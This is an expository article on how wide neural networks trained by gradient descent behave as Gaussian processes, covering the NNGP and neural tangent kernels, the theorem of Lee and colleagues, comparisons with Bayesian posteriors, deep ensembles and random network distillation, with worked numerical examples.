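# Wide neural networks as Gaussian processes during gradient-descent training: the theorem of Lee et al. and its limits

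## Wide networks, Gaussian processes and the two kernels

A neural network computes a function by passing an input through successive layers of simple units. Its weights and biases are adjustable numbers that determine the function, and training changes them step by step until the function fits a set of examples. Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same examples generally produce different functions. The function therefore has a distribution over runs, which describes, for example, its average value at a given input and how its values at two inputs vary together. For most networks this distribution has no usable formula. It becomes simple when the layers are very wide, because the function then approaches a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The mean and covariance of a Gaussian process determine its distribution.

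Radford Neal showed in 1994 that untrained networks with one hidden layer behave in this way, and in 2017 and 2018 several groups extended the result to deeper networks. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) extended it to networks trained by gradient descent on squared error. If the learning rate is small enough, the outputs remain Gaussian in the infinite-width limit at every positive training time. The paper also gives explicit formulas for the mean and covariance at each time.

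Those formulas use two kernels, which are functions that assign a number to each pair of inputs. K describes how the outputs vary together before training, and Θ describes how training changes them.

### The network and its parameterisation

Take a fully connected network with L hidden layers of n units each, where n is the width. Its input x has d coordinates and its output f(x) is a single number (several outputs add notation and little else). Each unit i in the first layer forms a weighted sum of the coordinates:

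h_i^(1)(x) = (σ_w/√d) Σ_j ω_ij^(1) x_j + σ_b β_i^(1)

Each later layer does the same with the units below it, after a fixed nonlinear function φ, the activation function, has acted on them:

h_i^(l+1)(x) = (σ_w/√n) Σ_j ω_ij^(l+1) φ(h_j^(l)(x)) + σ_b β_i^(l+1)

The output f(x) is the single sum in layer L+1. A common choice of φ is the ReLU, φ(u) = max(u, 0). The constants σ_w and σ_b set the typical size of the weights and biases. The trainable parameters are the ω's and β's, which are initialized independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. We write θ for the list of all these parameters.

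In the NTK parameterisation, each weight is σ_w ω/√n, where n is the layer's width and ω is a trainable parameter drawn with unit variance. Most software instead trains the whole weight directly and draws it with variance σ_w²/n. The random function at the start has the same distribution either way, but gradient descent behaves differently because a derivative with respect to ω carries an extra factor σ_w/√n. This factor allows the same learning rate (the size of each training step) to work at every width. Without it, the squared length of the gradient grows in proportion to n, so the learning rate has to shrink like 1/n.

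In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) report that their networks, with a learning rate of 1.0 and biases scaled down by a factor of ten, behaved much like a conventional network of width 100 with a learning rate of 0.01. Lee and colleagues (2019) show that networks train identically under the two parameterizations if each layer is given a suitable learning rate, so the choice between them matters little.

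### Why a wide untrained network is nearly Gaussian

In a network with one hidden layer, hidden unit j contributes the vector (σ_w/√n) ω_j (φ(h_j(x)), φ(h_j(x′))) to the pair of outputs (f(x), f(x′)) at two fixed inputs x and x′. The n contributions are independent and share one distribution, with mean zero and finite variance. By the central limit theorem, their sum is therefore nearly Gaussian when n is large, and the bias is already Gaussian. The same argument applies to any finite number of inputs. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) presents this modern form of Neal's reasoning.

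There is another way to see it, which is more useful for thinking about finite widths. Hold the hidden layer fixed and let only the final weights and bias vary. Then f(x) is a weighted sum of Gaussians, so the outputs are exactly Gaussian at any width, with covariance

K̂(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/n) Σ_j φ(h_j(x)) φ(h_j(x′))

But the hidden layer is also random, so K̂ varies from one draw of the network to the next. The outputs therefore follow a mixture of Gaussians with different covariances, which is not Gaussian. As n grows, K̂ converges to its expectation by the law of large numbers, and the mixture approaches a single Gaussian. At finite width, the untrained network's outputs deviate from a Gaussian only because K̂ is random.

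Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, builds a proof for deep networks on this observation and corrects a small error in Neal's thesis. Two outputs of a network depend on the same hidden layer, so they become independent only in the infinite-width limit, even though the weights leading into them are independent at any width.

Depth makes the proof harder because units in the second hidden layer all depend on the first, so the terms in the average K̂ are no longer independent. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (a paper on untrained networks, usually cited by its 2018 conference date), avoided the problem by sending the widths to infinity one layer at a time. Each layer then receives inputs that are already Gaussian and independent. In a real network every layer is finite at once, and Matthews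 and colleagues point out that the layer-by-layer argument does not settle that case, because a later layer receives inputs that are only approximately Gaussian, and the speed at which they become Gaussian might affect the layers above. Their own theorem lets all the layers grow together, even at different rates, for any continuous φ that grows no faster than linearly. Hanin also allows non-Gaussian weights, provided that they have mean zero and finite moments. The main step in that proof is to check that the dependence between units is weak enough for the law of large numbers to hold.

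The covariance of the limiting process is the NNGP kernel K. One computes it from the bottom layer upwards:

K^(1)(x, x′) = σ_w² (x·x′)/d + σ_b²

K^(l+1)(x, x′) = σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)] + σ_b²

Here (u, v) is a Gaussian pair with mean zero, variances K^(l)(x, x) and K^(l)(x′, x′), and covariance K^(l)(x, x′). The kernel K is K^(L+1). So for each pair of inputs, only three numbers pass from one layer to the next, however wide the network is.

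Neal's argument proves that a limit exists but does not give its covariance. In *Computing with infinite networks*, Williams derived the expectation analytically for certain activation functions, making it possible to predict with an infinite network using computation that grows as the cube of the number of training examples. The expectation also has a closed form for the ReLU. If s and s′ are the standard deviations of u and v, and α is the angle whose cosine is their correlation, then E[φ(u)φ(v)] = (s s′/2π)(sin α + (π − α) cos α).

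### Training in function space and the tangent kernel

Now let the network train on N examples (x_1, y_1), …, (x_N, y_N), with N fixed while the width grows. The squared error is C(θ) = ½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)². Gradient descent moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers C fastest. Letting the steps become infinitely small gives gradient flow, with a continuous training time t and learning rate η:

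dθ_t/dt = −η Σ_i (f_t(x_i) − y_i) ∇f_t(x_i)

where ∇ collects the derivatives with respect to every parameter. This is an equation for an enormous number of parameters, and what matters is the output. By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate ∇f_t(x)·dθ_t/dt. Substituting the previous line gives

df_t(x)/dt = −η Σ_i Θ̂_t(x, x_i) (f_t(x_i) − y_i), with Θ̂_t(x, x′) = ∇f_t(x)·∇f_t(x′)

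The function Θ̂_t is the empirical tangent kernel, which measures how much the parameters that influence the output at x also influence the output at x′. Correcting an error at a training input x_i also shifts the prediction at x when this overlap is large, and has no effect on it when the overlap is zero.

At the training inputs themselves one can write the equation in matrix form. With f_t(X) for the vector of N outputs, Y for the vector of targets, and Θ̂_t now for the N × N matrix of kernel values,

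df_t(X)/dt = −η Θ̂_t (f_t(X) − Y)

If r is the vector of errors f_t(X) − Y, the squared error falls at the rate η rᵀΘ̂_t r. This rate is never negative, and it is positive whenever Θ̂_t is positive definite and some error remains. Jacot and colleagues average the squared errors, while Lee and colleagues (2019) sum them, so for the same η training is N times slower with the average.

The equations so far are exact at every width, but they are of little use yet because Θ̂_t depends on the parameters, so it is random at initialisation and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinite width, Θ̂_0 tends to a non-random kernel Θ, called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and Θ̂_t stays equal to Θ over any fixed stretch of training. Their proof, like the earlier one for untrained networks, sends the layer widths to infinity one after another. Replacing Θ̂_t with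 the constant Θ makes the training equation linear, and its solution turns Gaussian starting values into Gaussian trained values.

Like K, the NTK has a recursion over layers:

Θ^(1)(x, x′) = K^(1)(x, x′)

Θ^(l+1)(x, x′) = K^(l+1)(x, x′) + σ_w² Θ^(l)(x, x′) E[φ′(u)φ′(v)]

with (u, v) the same Gaussian pair as before, φ′ the derivative of φ, and Θ = Θ^(L+1). To see where the two terms come from, split the parameters that feed a unit in layer l+1 into those of its own layer and those of the layers below.

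The derivative with respect to the layer's own parameter ω_j is (σ_w/√n) φ(h_j), and the derivative with respect to its bias parameter is σ_b. The inner product of these derivatives at x and x′ equals the average K̂ from the previous subsection, which tends to K^(l+1).

A parameter in a lower layer affects the sum only through the units h_j of layer l, and the derivative of the sum with respect to h_j is (σ_w/√n) ω_j φ′(h_j). The lower layers therefore contribute a double sum over pairs of units j and k. In the limit, the gradients of two different units have zero inner product, and those of a single unit have inner product Θ^(l)(x, x′). The double sum then reduces to Θ^(l)(x, x′) times the average over j of σ_w² ω_j² φ′(h_j(x)) φ′(h_j(x′)). Since ω_j² has mean 1, this converges to the second term by the law of large numbers. Jacot and colleagues accordingly interpret the K term as learning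 in the last layer and the other term as learning in the layers below.

The distribution of the trained network depends on both kernels, which are not multiples of each other. Suppose the network has ReLU units, σ_w² = 2 and no biases, and let q be the first-layer variance 2‖x‖²/d. The expectation E[φ(u)²] is then half the variance of u, so K(x, x) = q at every depth. Each additional layer adds q to the NTK, which gives Θ(x, x) = (L+1)q. With one hidden layer and two perpendicular inputs of equal length, both kernels assign the pair the value q/π, about 0.32q. Dividing by the diagonal values gives a correlation of 0.32 under K and 0.16 under Θ.

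### Kinds of convergence and a distance between distributions

The tangent kernel at initialisation converges in probability to Θ, meaning that for any ε > 0, the probability that Θ̂_0(x, x′) differs from Θ(x, x′) by more than ε goes to zero as the width n grows. A single very wide network will therefore almost certainly have a kernel close to Θ.

The outputs converge only in distribution. *Large-width functional asymptotics for deep Gaussian neural networks* (Bracale, Favaro and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition, in which f_n converges in distribution to f if E[g(f_n)] approaches E[g(f)] for every bounded continuous function g. Loosely, the probabilities of events approach those under the limiting distribution. As width grows, a histogram of outputs from many independently initialised networks approaches a Gaussian curve, although the output of a single network does not settle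 on a particular value. Neither definition specifies a rate of convergence.

To say how far apart two distributions are at a given width one needs a distance, and much of the literature on wide networks uses the Wasserstein distance. Suppose X follows one law and Y the other. A coupling is any way of drawing X and Y together that leaves each with its own law. For p ≥ 1, Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs*, define

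W_p(X, Y) = the smallest value of (E‖X − Y‖^p)^(1/p) over all couplings

W1 is the least average distance between the paired quantities, and W2 is the least root-mean-square distance (strictly, both are infima). Since W1 ≤ W2, a bound on W2 implies the same bound on W1, but not the reverse.

For two Gaussians on the line, with means m_1 and m_2 and standard deviations s_1 and s_2, the best coupling pairs each quantile of one with the same quantile of the other. The difference X − Y then has mean m_1 − m_2 and standard deviation |s_1 − s_2|, which gives

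W2² = (m_1 − m_2)² + (s_1 − s_2)²

Boumaza, Santagostini and colleagues give the same formula in terms of variances in the documentation for the R function *wassersteinpar*. For example, a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at distance √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 from one with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1.4. The distance is in the same units as the output, so it is easy to compare with an error large enough to matter.

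If one of the distributions is not Gaussian, W2² has a further term. Bioconductor's *2-Wasserstein distance calculation* splits W2² between one-dimensional distributions into location, size and shape terms. The shape term is 2 s_1 s_2 (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between matching quantiles. For two Gaussians, ρ = 1 and the shape term is zero.

By contrast, in an untrained network with one hidden layer, the hidden sums h_j are exactly Gaussian at every width, as Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026) note in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*. The expectation of K̂ is therefore exactly K, so at any single input the output has the same mean and variance as its limit, and only the shape term remains. After training, this is no longer guaranteed, and all three terms can contribute.

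### Finitely many inputs or the whole function

Everything above concerns a network's values at a finite list of inputs. That is enough for many purposes, since any dataset is finite, but it does not imply that the random function as a whole converges. For example, suppose a function on the interval from 0 to 1 is zero except for a spike of height 1 and width 1/n at a random position. Its values at any fixed list of points converge to zero, because the probability that the spike misses them all approaches 1 as n grows, but its maximum is 1 for every n.

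Results for finite lists of inputs therefore do not cover properties that depend on a continuum of inputs. The theorem of Matthews and colleagues allows a countably infinite list, but they note that it still does not cover properties such as continuity, boundedness and differentiability. Bracale and colleagues add the distribution of the maximum over an interval.

Closing the gap requires a condition called uniform tightness, which prevents the random functions from becoming ever more jagged as n grows. Bracale and colleagues verify it for untrained networks with a Lipschitz φ (one whose slope is bounded). They show that some moment of |f(x) − f(x′)| is at most a constant times a high enough power of ‖x − x′‖, with the same constant at every width. Their limiting process is continuous. Hanin proves that the whole function converges on any closed and bounded set of inputs, for activation functions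 whose derivative grows no faster than a polynomial.

Error bounds divide in the same way. According to Wiederhold and colleagues, bounds for a finite set of inputs apply to almost any inputs but loosen as the set grows, while bounds for the whole function avoid this but mostly require restricted inputs, a weaker distance or a slower rate. The 2019 theorem of Lee and colleagues is a finite-input result, which gives the limiting law of the trained outputs at chosen test points but does not cover the largest deviation over a whole region of inputs.

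## The Gaussian process that training produces

A simpler model has a constant tangent kernel at every width, while a real network has one only in the infinite-width limit. Solving the simpler model gives the formulas for the trained Gaussian process.

### The linearised network and its solution

The linearised network is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network in its parameters around their initial values:

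f_t^lin(x) = f_0(x) + ∇f_0(x)·(θ_t − θ_0)

The linearized model is linear in the parameters but usually not in the input, because f_0 and ∇f_0 are usually nonlinear functions of x. Its gradient with respect to the parameters is ∇f_0(x) for all parameter values, so its tangent kernel stays equal to Θ̂_0 throughout training. Lee and colleagues solve its gradient flow on squared error as follows.

Begin with the training inputs, and let r_t = f_t^lin(X) − Y be the vector of N errors. The training equation is

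dr_t/dt = −η Θ̂_0 r_t

Since the matrix Θ̂_0 does not change, the solution is a matrix exponential:

r_t = e^(−ηΘ̂_0 t) r_0

The error along an eigenvector of Θ̂_0 with eigenvalue λ shrinks by the factor e^(−ηλt), so training removes error faster along eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues.

Now take any other input x, and write Θ̂_0(x, X) for the row of kernel values between x and the training inputs. The output at x changes at the rate −η Θ̂_0(x, X) r_t. Substitute the solution for r_t and integrate from 0 to t. If Θ̂_0 is invertible, the integral of η e^(−ηΘ̂_0 s) is Θ̂_0⁻¹(I − e^(−ηΘ̂_0 t)), which gives

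f_t^lin(x) = f_0(x) + Â_t(x) (Y − f_0(X)), with Â_t(x) = Θ̂_0(x, X) Θ̂_0⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηΘ̂_0 t))

So the output at time t is the initial output plus a weighted sum of the initial errors at the training inputs (label minus output). The N weights in Â_t(x) depend on the kernel and the training time but not on the labels. Collecting terms gives

f_t^lin(x) = Â_t(x) Y + f_0(x) − Â_t(x) f_0(X)

For a given kernel, this is an affine function of the initial outputs, meaning a linear function plus a constant. One can therefore compute the whole course of training from the initial outputs and initial kernel, without running gradient descent.

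Gradient descent with steps of finite size has almost the same solution. Each step multiplies the error by I − ηΘ̂_0, so after i steps (I − ηΘ̂_0)^i replaces the exponential.

### The limiting mean and covariance

At finite width, the weights Â_t(x) and the initial outputs are both random, and both depend on the same initial parameters. Their limits are of different kinds. The kernel Θ̂_0 converges in probability to Θ, so Â_t(x) converges to the fixed row

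A_t(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηΘ(X, X) t))

The initial outputs remain random and converge in distribution to a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance K. Combining the two limits with Slutsky's theorem shows that the trained output converges in distribution to a fixed affine function of jointly Gaussian variables, which is itself Gaussian.

Its mean comes from the labels alone, because the initial outputs average to zero:

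μ_t(x) = A_t(x) Y

For the covariance, multiply f_0(x) − A_t(x) f_0(X) by the same expression at x′ and take the expectation:

V_t(x, x′) = K(x, x′) − A_t(x) K(X, x′) − K(x, X) A_t(x′)ᵀ + A_t(x) K(X, X) A_t(x′)ᵀ

These are the time-dependent formulas of Lee and colleagues, in slightly shorter notation. At t = 0 the weights are zero, and the formulas return the untrained process with mean 0 and covariance K. As t grows the exponential vanishes and A_t(x) tends to A_∞(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹. The mean is then the prediction of kernel regression with the NTK, a function that passes through every label. (This is the result of letting the width go to infinity first and the training time afterwards.)

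At the training inputs, the covariance matrix simplifies to e^(−ηΘt) K e^(−ηΘt), with both kernels evaluated at X, and shrinks to zero as training proceeds. The outputs of networks with different initialisations therefore converge to the same values on the training set, but they generally still differ at other inputs. At an input x where Θ(x, X) = 0, training does not change the output, which keeps its initial variance K(x, x).

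Of the two kernels, only Θ appears in the mean, while both appear in the covariance. These results are for the linearised network, but a sufficiently wide real network has the same limit because its tangent kernel hardly changes during training.

### An example with one training point

With a single training point, every matrix in these formulas is a number. Suppose the label is 1 and the learning rate is 1, and take the following kernel values, which are chosen for easy arithmetic:

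- at the training point, Θ = 2 and K = 1;
- between the training point and the test point, Θ = 1 and K = 0.6;
- at the test point, K = 1.

These kernel values are fairly close to those of a real network. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, σ_w² = 2, no biases and first-layer variance 1, two inputs of equal length at an angle of 60° give Θ = 0.94 and K = 0.61. Either input paired with itself gives exactly Θ = 2 and K = 1.

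The weight A_t at the test point is a = 0.5(1 − e^(−2t)). Since the label is 1, the mean is also a, and the variance is 1 − 1.2a + a². At the training point, the mean is 1 − e^(−2t) and the variance is e^(−4t).

| Time t | Mean at test point | Variance at test point | Mean at training point | Variance at training point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.316 | 0.721 | 0.632 | 0.135 |
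| ∞ | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1 | 0 |

Training determines the output at the training point completely, but it removes only about a third of the variance at the test point.

The example uses gradient flow, where η only sets the speed of training. With discrete steps, a learning rate of 1 would multiply the error by 1 − 2 = −1 at each step, so the error would keep changing sign without shrinking.

### Why this is generally not a Bayesian posterior

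Bayesian inference also turns a random function and a set of labels into a new random function. It begins with a prior, a distribution over functions chosen before seeing the data, and conditions it on the data to obtain the posterior. If the prior is the untrained process, with mean zero and covariance K, and the labels contain no noise, the posterior is a Gaussian process with

mean K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y

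covariance K(x, x′) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x′)

Exact Bayesian inference over all the weights of a network also approaches this posterior as the width grows with the data fixed. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) credits this result to Hron and colleagues (2020).

In the example, its mean at the test point is 0.6 and its variance is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Gradient descent gives nearly the same variance, 0.65, but a lower mean, 0.5.

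To see where the difference comes from, consider how one could draw a sample from the posterior. Draw a function f_0 from the prior and correct it so that it passes through the labels:

f_0(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f_0(X))

This works because the remainder f_0(x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ f_0(X) is uncorrelated with f_0(X), the values at the training inputs. The two are jointly Gaussian, so they are also independent, and conditioning on f_0(X) does not change the remainder's distribution.

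A fully trained wide network computes almost the same expression. It also starts from a function with covariance K, but the correction uses Θ in place of K. The remainder is still correlated with the initial values at the training inputs, so the result is not a posterior sample.

The mismatch can only add variance, because the weights K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ give the smallest error of any linear prediction of f_0(x) from f_0(X), and gradient descent generally uses other weights. In the example, the variance equals 0.64 + (a − 0.6)², so it cannot fall below 0.64. The variance can even end above its initial value, which never happens when a Gaussian process is conditioned on observed values. If K between the two points were 0.2 and everything else stayed the same, the final variance would be 1.05.

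Lee and colleagues conclude that gradient descent does not draw samples from the posterior of any probabilistic model, which is a little too strong if taken literally. For any one training set, one can construct a prior whose posterior matches the trained process. In the example, a prior with variance 1 at the training point, variance 0.9 at the test point and covariance 0.5 between them gives exactly the trained process's mean of 0.5 and variance of 0.65.

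In general, no single prior has a posterior that matches the trained process for every training set. Without any training data the process has covariance K, so K would have to be the prior kernel. With one training point x_1, the posterior mean would then match the mean of the trained process only if Θ(x, x_1)/Θ(x_1, x_1) equalled K(x, x_1)/K(x_1, x_1). This holds for all pairs of inputs only if Θ is a constant multiple of K.

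*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) shows that averaging over separately trained networks is exact Bayesian averaging under a prior learned from the data. This learned prior is a mixture of point masses. The finding does not conflict with the result of Lee and colleagues, which concerns priors chosen before seeing the data.

Lee and colleagues note that a network with no biases and the identity as its activation function may be an exception. The recursions for the two kernels then give Θ = (L+1)K, and the constant cancels in A_∞(x), so full training yields the posterior under K. But such a network can represent only linear functions of its input, and the kernel matrix is invertible only if the training points don't outnumber the input coordinates.

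### Training only the last layer

Gradient descent does produce posterior samples in a more useful case, where every parameter below the output layer is frozen at its initial value and only the final weights and bias are trained. The network is exactly linear in the trained parameters, so it equals its linearisation at every width. Its tangent kernel contains only the last layer's contribution, the average K̂, which tends to K. The initial function and the correction then use the same kernel, and the trained output becomes a posterior sample as t goes to infinity. Matthews and others described this way of sampling in 2017 as "sample-then-optimize".

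On the way there, Lee and colleagues find that the mean and variance are

μ_t(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηKt)) Y

V_t(x, x) = K(x, x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−2ηKt)) K(X, x)

with K in the exponents evaluated at X. The process moves from the prior to the posterior, though stopping early does not give the posterior for noisy labels, as one might hope. In a Gaussian process posterior with Gaussian noise, the same matrix multiplies Y in the mean and K(X, x) in the variance. Here the exponents differ by a factor of 2, so the variance approaches its final value faster than the mean does.

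The drawback of this method is that the hidden layers never learn. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) describes the earlier layers as mere random feature extractors.

### What the randomness describes

Under gradient flow on the whole training set, the initial parameters are the only source of randomness. The variance V_t(x, x) therefore measures how much the output at x varies across an ensemble of networks with the same architecture and training data but independent initial parameters, not the confidence of any one network.

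In the example, the standard deviation at the test point after training is 0.81, so about two thirds of trained networks would give an output between −0.31 and 1.31. Someone who had trained a single network and obtained 1.1 could not tell from this output that another run might well give 0. Estimating the spread requires training several networks or computing the two kernels. Lee and colleagues trained 100 wide networks and also computed the kernels, and the results agreed closely.

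Averaging the outputs of infinitely many networks removes the effect of the initialisation, so *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) equates the output of an infinite ensemble with the process mean. With ten networks, the average in the example still has variance 0.065, a standard deviation of about 0.25.

The labels do not appear in the formula for V_t. If the label in the example were 100, the mean would be 50 and the variance would still be 0.65. Nor would the ensemble spread out more if the labels were noisy or hard to reconcile with each other. It measures how much of the initial function survives at x. This may be a reasonable guide to how far x is from the training data, but it is not an estimate of the likely error. (The variance of an ordinary Gaussian process posterior with a fixed kernel and noise level ignores the labels too.)

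An individual trained network has a different Bayesian interpretation. In *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) point out that its output is the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with the tangent kernel as covariance, no observation noise, and the network's own initial function f_0 as prior mean. In this interpretation, an ensemble is a collection of posterior means, each with a different random prior mean, and the spread between them is not the posterior variance of any one of those models.

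*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and a penalty on the parameters. Each network corresponds to the most probable function under a different prior mean, and the spread over initialisations again differs from Bayesian uncertainty.

### Adding the missing variance

Since the difficulty is a mismatch between two kernels, one remedy is to change the initial function so that its covariance is Θ. He and colleagues do this by adding a second random function δ to each network:

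δ(x) = ∇f_0(x)·θ*

Here θ* is an independent draw of the initial parameters with the last layer's entries set to zero. In the infinite-width limit, δ is independent of f_0 and has covariance Θ − K, the contribution of the lower layers to the NTK. The sum f_0 + δ therefore has covariance K + (Θ − K) = Θ. Because training does not change δ, adding it leaves the gradients and the tangent kernel unchanged, so the correction also uses Θ. The fully trained output is then a sample from the posterior under Θ.

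The extra variance can be large. If Θ = 2 at the test point in the example, the posterior under Θ has mean 0.5, as with ordinary training, but its variance is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 instead of 0.65. He et al. prove that, in general, the covariance of a standard ensemble lies between the covariances of the posteriors under K and Θ.

Whether more caution is better depends on the use. He et al. trained ensembles on the first 700,000 records of a year of flight delays and tested them on later records. The modified ensembles did slightly worse than standard ones when the test data resembled the training data, and better as the test data became less similar. On handwritten digits, modified ensembles of ten networks made about 0.2% more errors than standard ones. But when the test set also included images from a different dataset, and every prediction on those images counted as wrong, the modified ensembles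 had an error rate over 15% lower on predictions made with confidence above 0.6. A comparison on colour photographs showed no clear difference of this kind.

### Observation noise and a chosen prior mean

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues concentrate on the posterior mean, and make two changes to training. The first allows for noise in the labels. They add a penalty on the distance that the parameters travel, so that the loss becomes

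½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² + ½ β ‖θ − θ_0‖²

For the linearised network the effect is easy to derive. At the minimum the gradient is zero, which means that the parameter change is a combination of the N training gradients, ∇f_0(X)ᵀc, with βc = Y − f(X). Since f(X) = f_0(X) + Θ̂_0 c, the coefficients satisfy (Θ̂_0 + βI)c = Y − f_0(X). The trained output is therefore

f_∞^lin(x) = f_0(x) + Θ̂_0(x, X) (Θ̂_0 + βI)⁻¹ (Y − f_0(X))

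This is the formula for a Gaussian process posterior mean when the labels have noise of variance β. Earlier work had used the same penalty and assumed that a wide network would stay close to its linearisation. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that it does, using a new argument because the usual one relies on the training error falling to zero, which does not happen with a penalty.

In the example, β = 0.5 changes the weight to 1/(2 + 0.5) = 0.4. The ensemble mean is then also 0.4, which equals the posterior mean under Θ with noise variance 0.5. The ensemble variance still depends on both kernels and is 1 − 0.48 + 0.16 = 0.68, while the posterior variance is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. The penalty thus corrects the mean for noise but does not make the variance match the posterior's. To obtain the full posterior for noisy labels, He and colleagues combine a penalty of this type with the function δ and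 add independent noise to each network's labels.

The second change removes the random initial function. For any chosen function m, one trains the shifted network

f̃(x, θ) = f(x, θ) − f(x, θ_0) + m(x)

It starts exactly at m and has the same gradients as the original. In the infinite-width limit its final output is

m(x) + Θ(x, X) (Θ(X, X) + βI)⁻¹ (Y − m(X))

This is the posterior mean under Θ with prior mean m, and it no longer depends on the initialisation. One training run replaces the average over a large ensemble, but it requires storing the initial parameters and evaluating the initial network at each prediction. Setting the last layer's initial weights to zero would also make the network start from zero, but it would change the kernel, because the gradients of the lower layers pass through those weights and would vanish.

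Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues also tried a trained network as the prior mean m. They trained a network on one regression task, used it as m for a second task with the same low-frequency component, and compared this with training from scratch. Using the trained network as m gave lower test error on the second task throughout, most clearly with 20 training points or fewer.

However, shifting gives no information about uncertainty. In the example with m = 0 and β = 0.5, every wide shifted network outputs 0.4, so the variance between them is zero.

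### Random network distillation

A single network can still estimate the spread of an ensemble. Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a network u to imitate a fixed, randomly initialised target network g on the training inputs. The error u − g at a new input is then used to measure how unfamiliar that input is. The method has been popular in reinforcement learning, where it directs a program towards new situations, but it was unclear what kind of uncertainty the error represents.

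Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, answer this in the infinite-width limit. Put g(X) in place of the labels in the linearised solution and subtract g(x):

u_∞(x) − g(x) = (u_0(x) − g(x)) − A_∞(x) (u_0(X) − g(X))

This has the same form as the random part of an ordinary trained network, with u_0 − g in place of f_0. The difference of two independent untrained networks has covariance 2K, so the expected squared error is exactly twice the ensemble variance. In the example it would be 1.3, and half of that is 0.65. (One corollary in the paper omits the factor of one half, but its proof includes it.)

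In practice the networks have many outputs that share hidden layers. Zanger and colleagues show that these outputs are independent in the limit. With M outputs, half the average squared error has the same distribution as the sample variance of an ensemble of M + 1 networks.

They then use the construction of He and colleagues to give the error a Bayesian interpretation. The new target is a function like δ, built from the gradients of u at its initialisation and an independent set of parameters, with covariance Θ − K. The initial error then has covariance Θ, and the final error is a sample from the posterior under Θ minus the posterior mean. Adding an estimate of that mean gives a posterior sample, and M outputs give M independent samples. The shifted network of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues would be one way to obtain the mean.

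Zanger and colleagues call this the exact Bayesian posterior of an infinitely wide network. The name can be confusing, because exact inference over the original network's weights gives the posterior under K. The posterior under Θ comes from a different model, whose output is linear in the gradient features and whose parameters each have a standard Gaussian prior. In the example, the posterior under K has mean 0.6 and variance 0.64, and the posterior under Θ has mean 0.5 and variance 1.5, so it matters which one a method samples from.

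*Contextual Similarity Distillation* (Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to predict ensemble variance, using kernel values as labels. It starts from the formula for the posterior variance under Θ, which is correct for ensembles with the added function δ but overestimates the variance of ordinary ensembles.

To test the 2026 results at finite width, Zanger, Wu and colleagues trained small networks on ten points in three dimensions. They compared the variance across 512 separate networks with the errors of a single distillation model with 512 outputs. The discrepancy fell sharply as width increased, in both the standard and the Bayesian version. The theory assumes full-batch gradient flow and a fixed training set. In reinforcement learning the data keep changing as the program explores, and it is an open question whether the equivalence still holds.

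## The theorem and the conditions it needs

The formulas for μ_t and V_t describe the linearised network in the infinite-width limit. Lee and colleagues prove that a real network has the same limit if its architecture, data and training meet certain conditions. Some of these conditions only simplify the proof, but networks that violate the others behave differently.

### What the theorem states

Let λ_min and λ_max be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the N × N matrix Θ(X, X), and let η_critical = 2/(λ_min + λ_max). Theorem 2.1, which the main text states informally, compares the network with its linearisation. The supplement gives the quantifiers, which in the NTK parameterisation are as follows.

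Fix a learning rate η < η_critical and any δ > 0. Then there are constants R and κ and a threshold width n* such that, for every n ≥ n*, gradient descent satisfies all of the following with probability at least 1 − δ over the initial parameters:

- after i steps, the training error ‖f_i(X) − Y‖ is at most R(1 − ηλ_min/3)^i;
- the parameters never move further than 3κR/λ_min from their initial values;
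- the change in the tangent kernel, ‖Θ̂_t − Θ̂_0‖, never exceeds 6κ³R/(λ_min√n).

Moreover, for any fixed test input x with ‖x‖ ≤ 1, there is a threshold width beyond which, again with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f_t(x) − f_t^lin(x)| ≤ CR²/√n for all t ≥ 0

where C does not depend on n. Theorem 2.2 follows by letting n grow: for every such x and every t, f_t(x) converges in distribution to a Gaussian with mean μ_t(x) and variance V_t(x, x).

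One chooses δ first, and R and n* depend on it, because a small fraction of initialisations start with large errors and the bounds must cover more of them when δ is smaller. The probability is only over the initial draw, and for a good draw the bounds hold at all training times together. This is stronger than the result of Jacot and colleagues, which covers a fixed stretch of training. The test input is fixed before the draw. For m test inputs, one can apply the theorem to each with δ/m in place of δ, so the outputs at any finite list of test inputs are jointly Gaussian in the limit.

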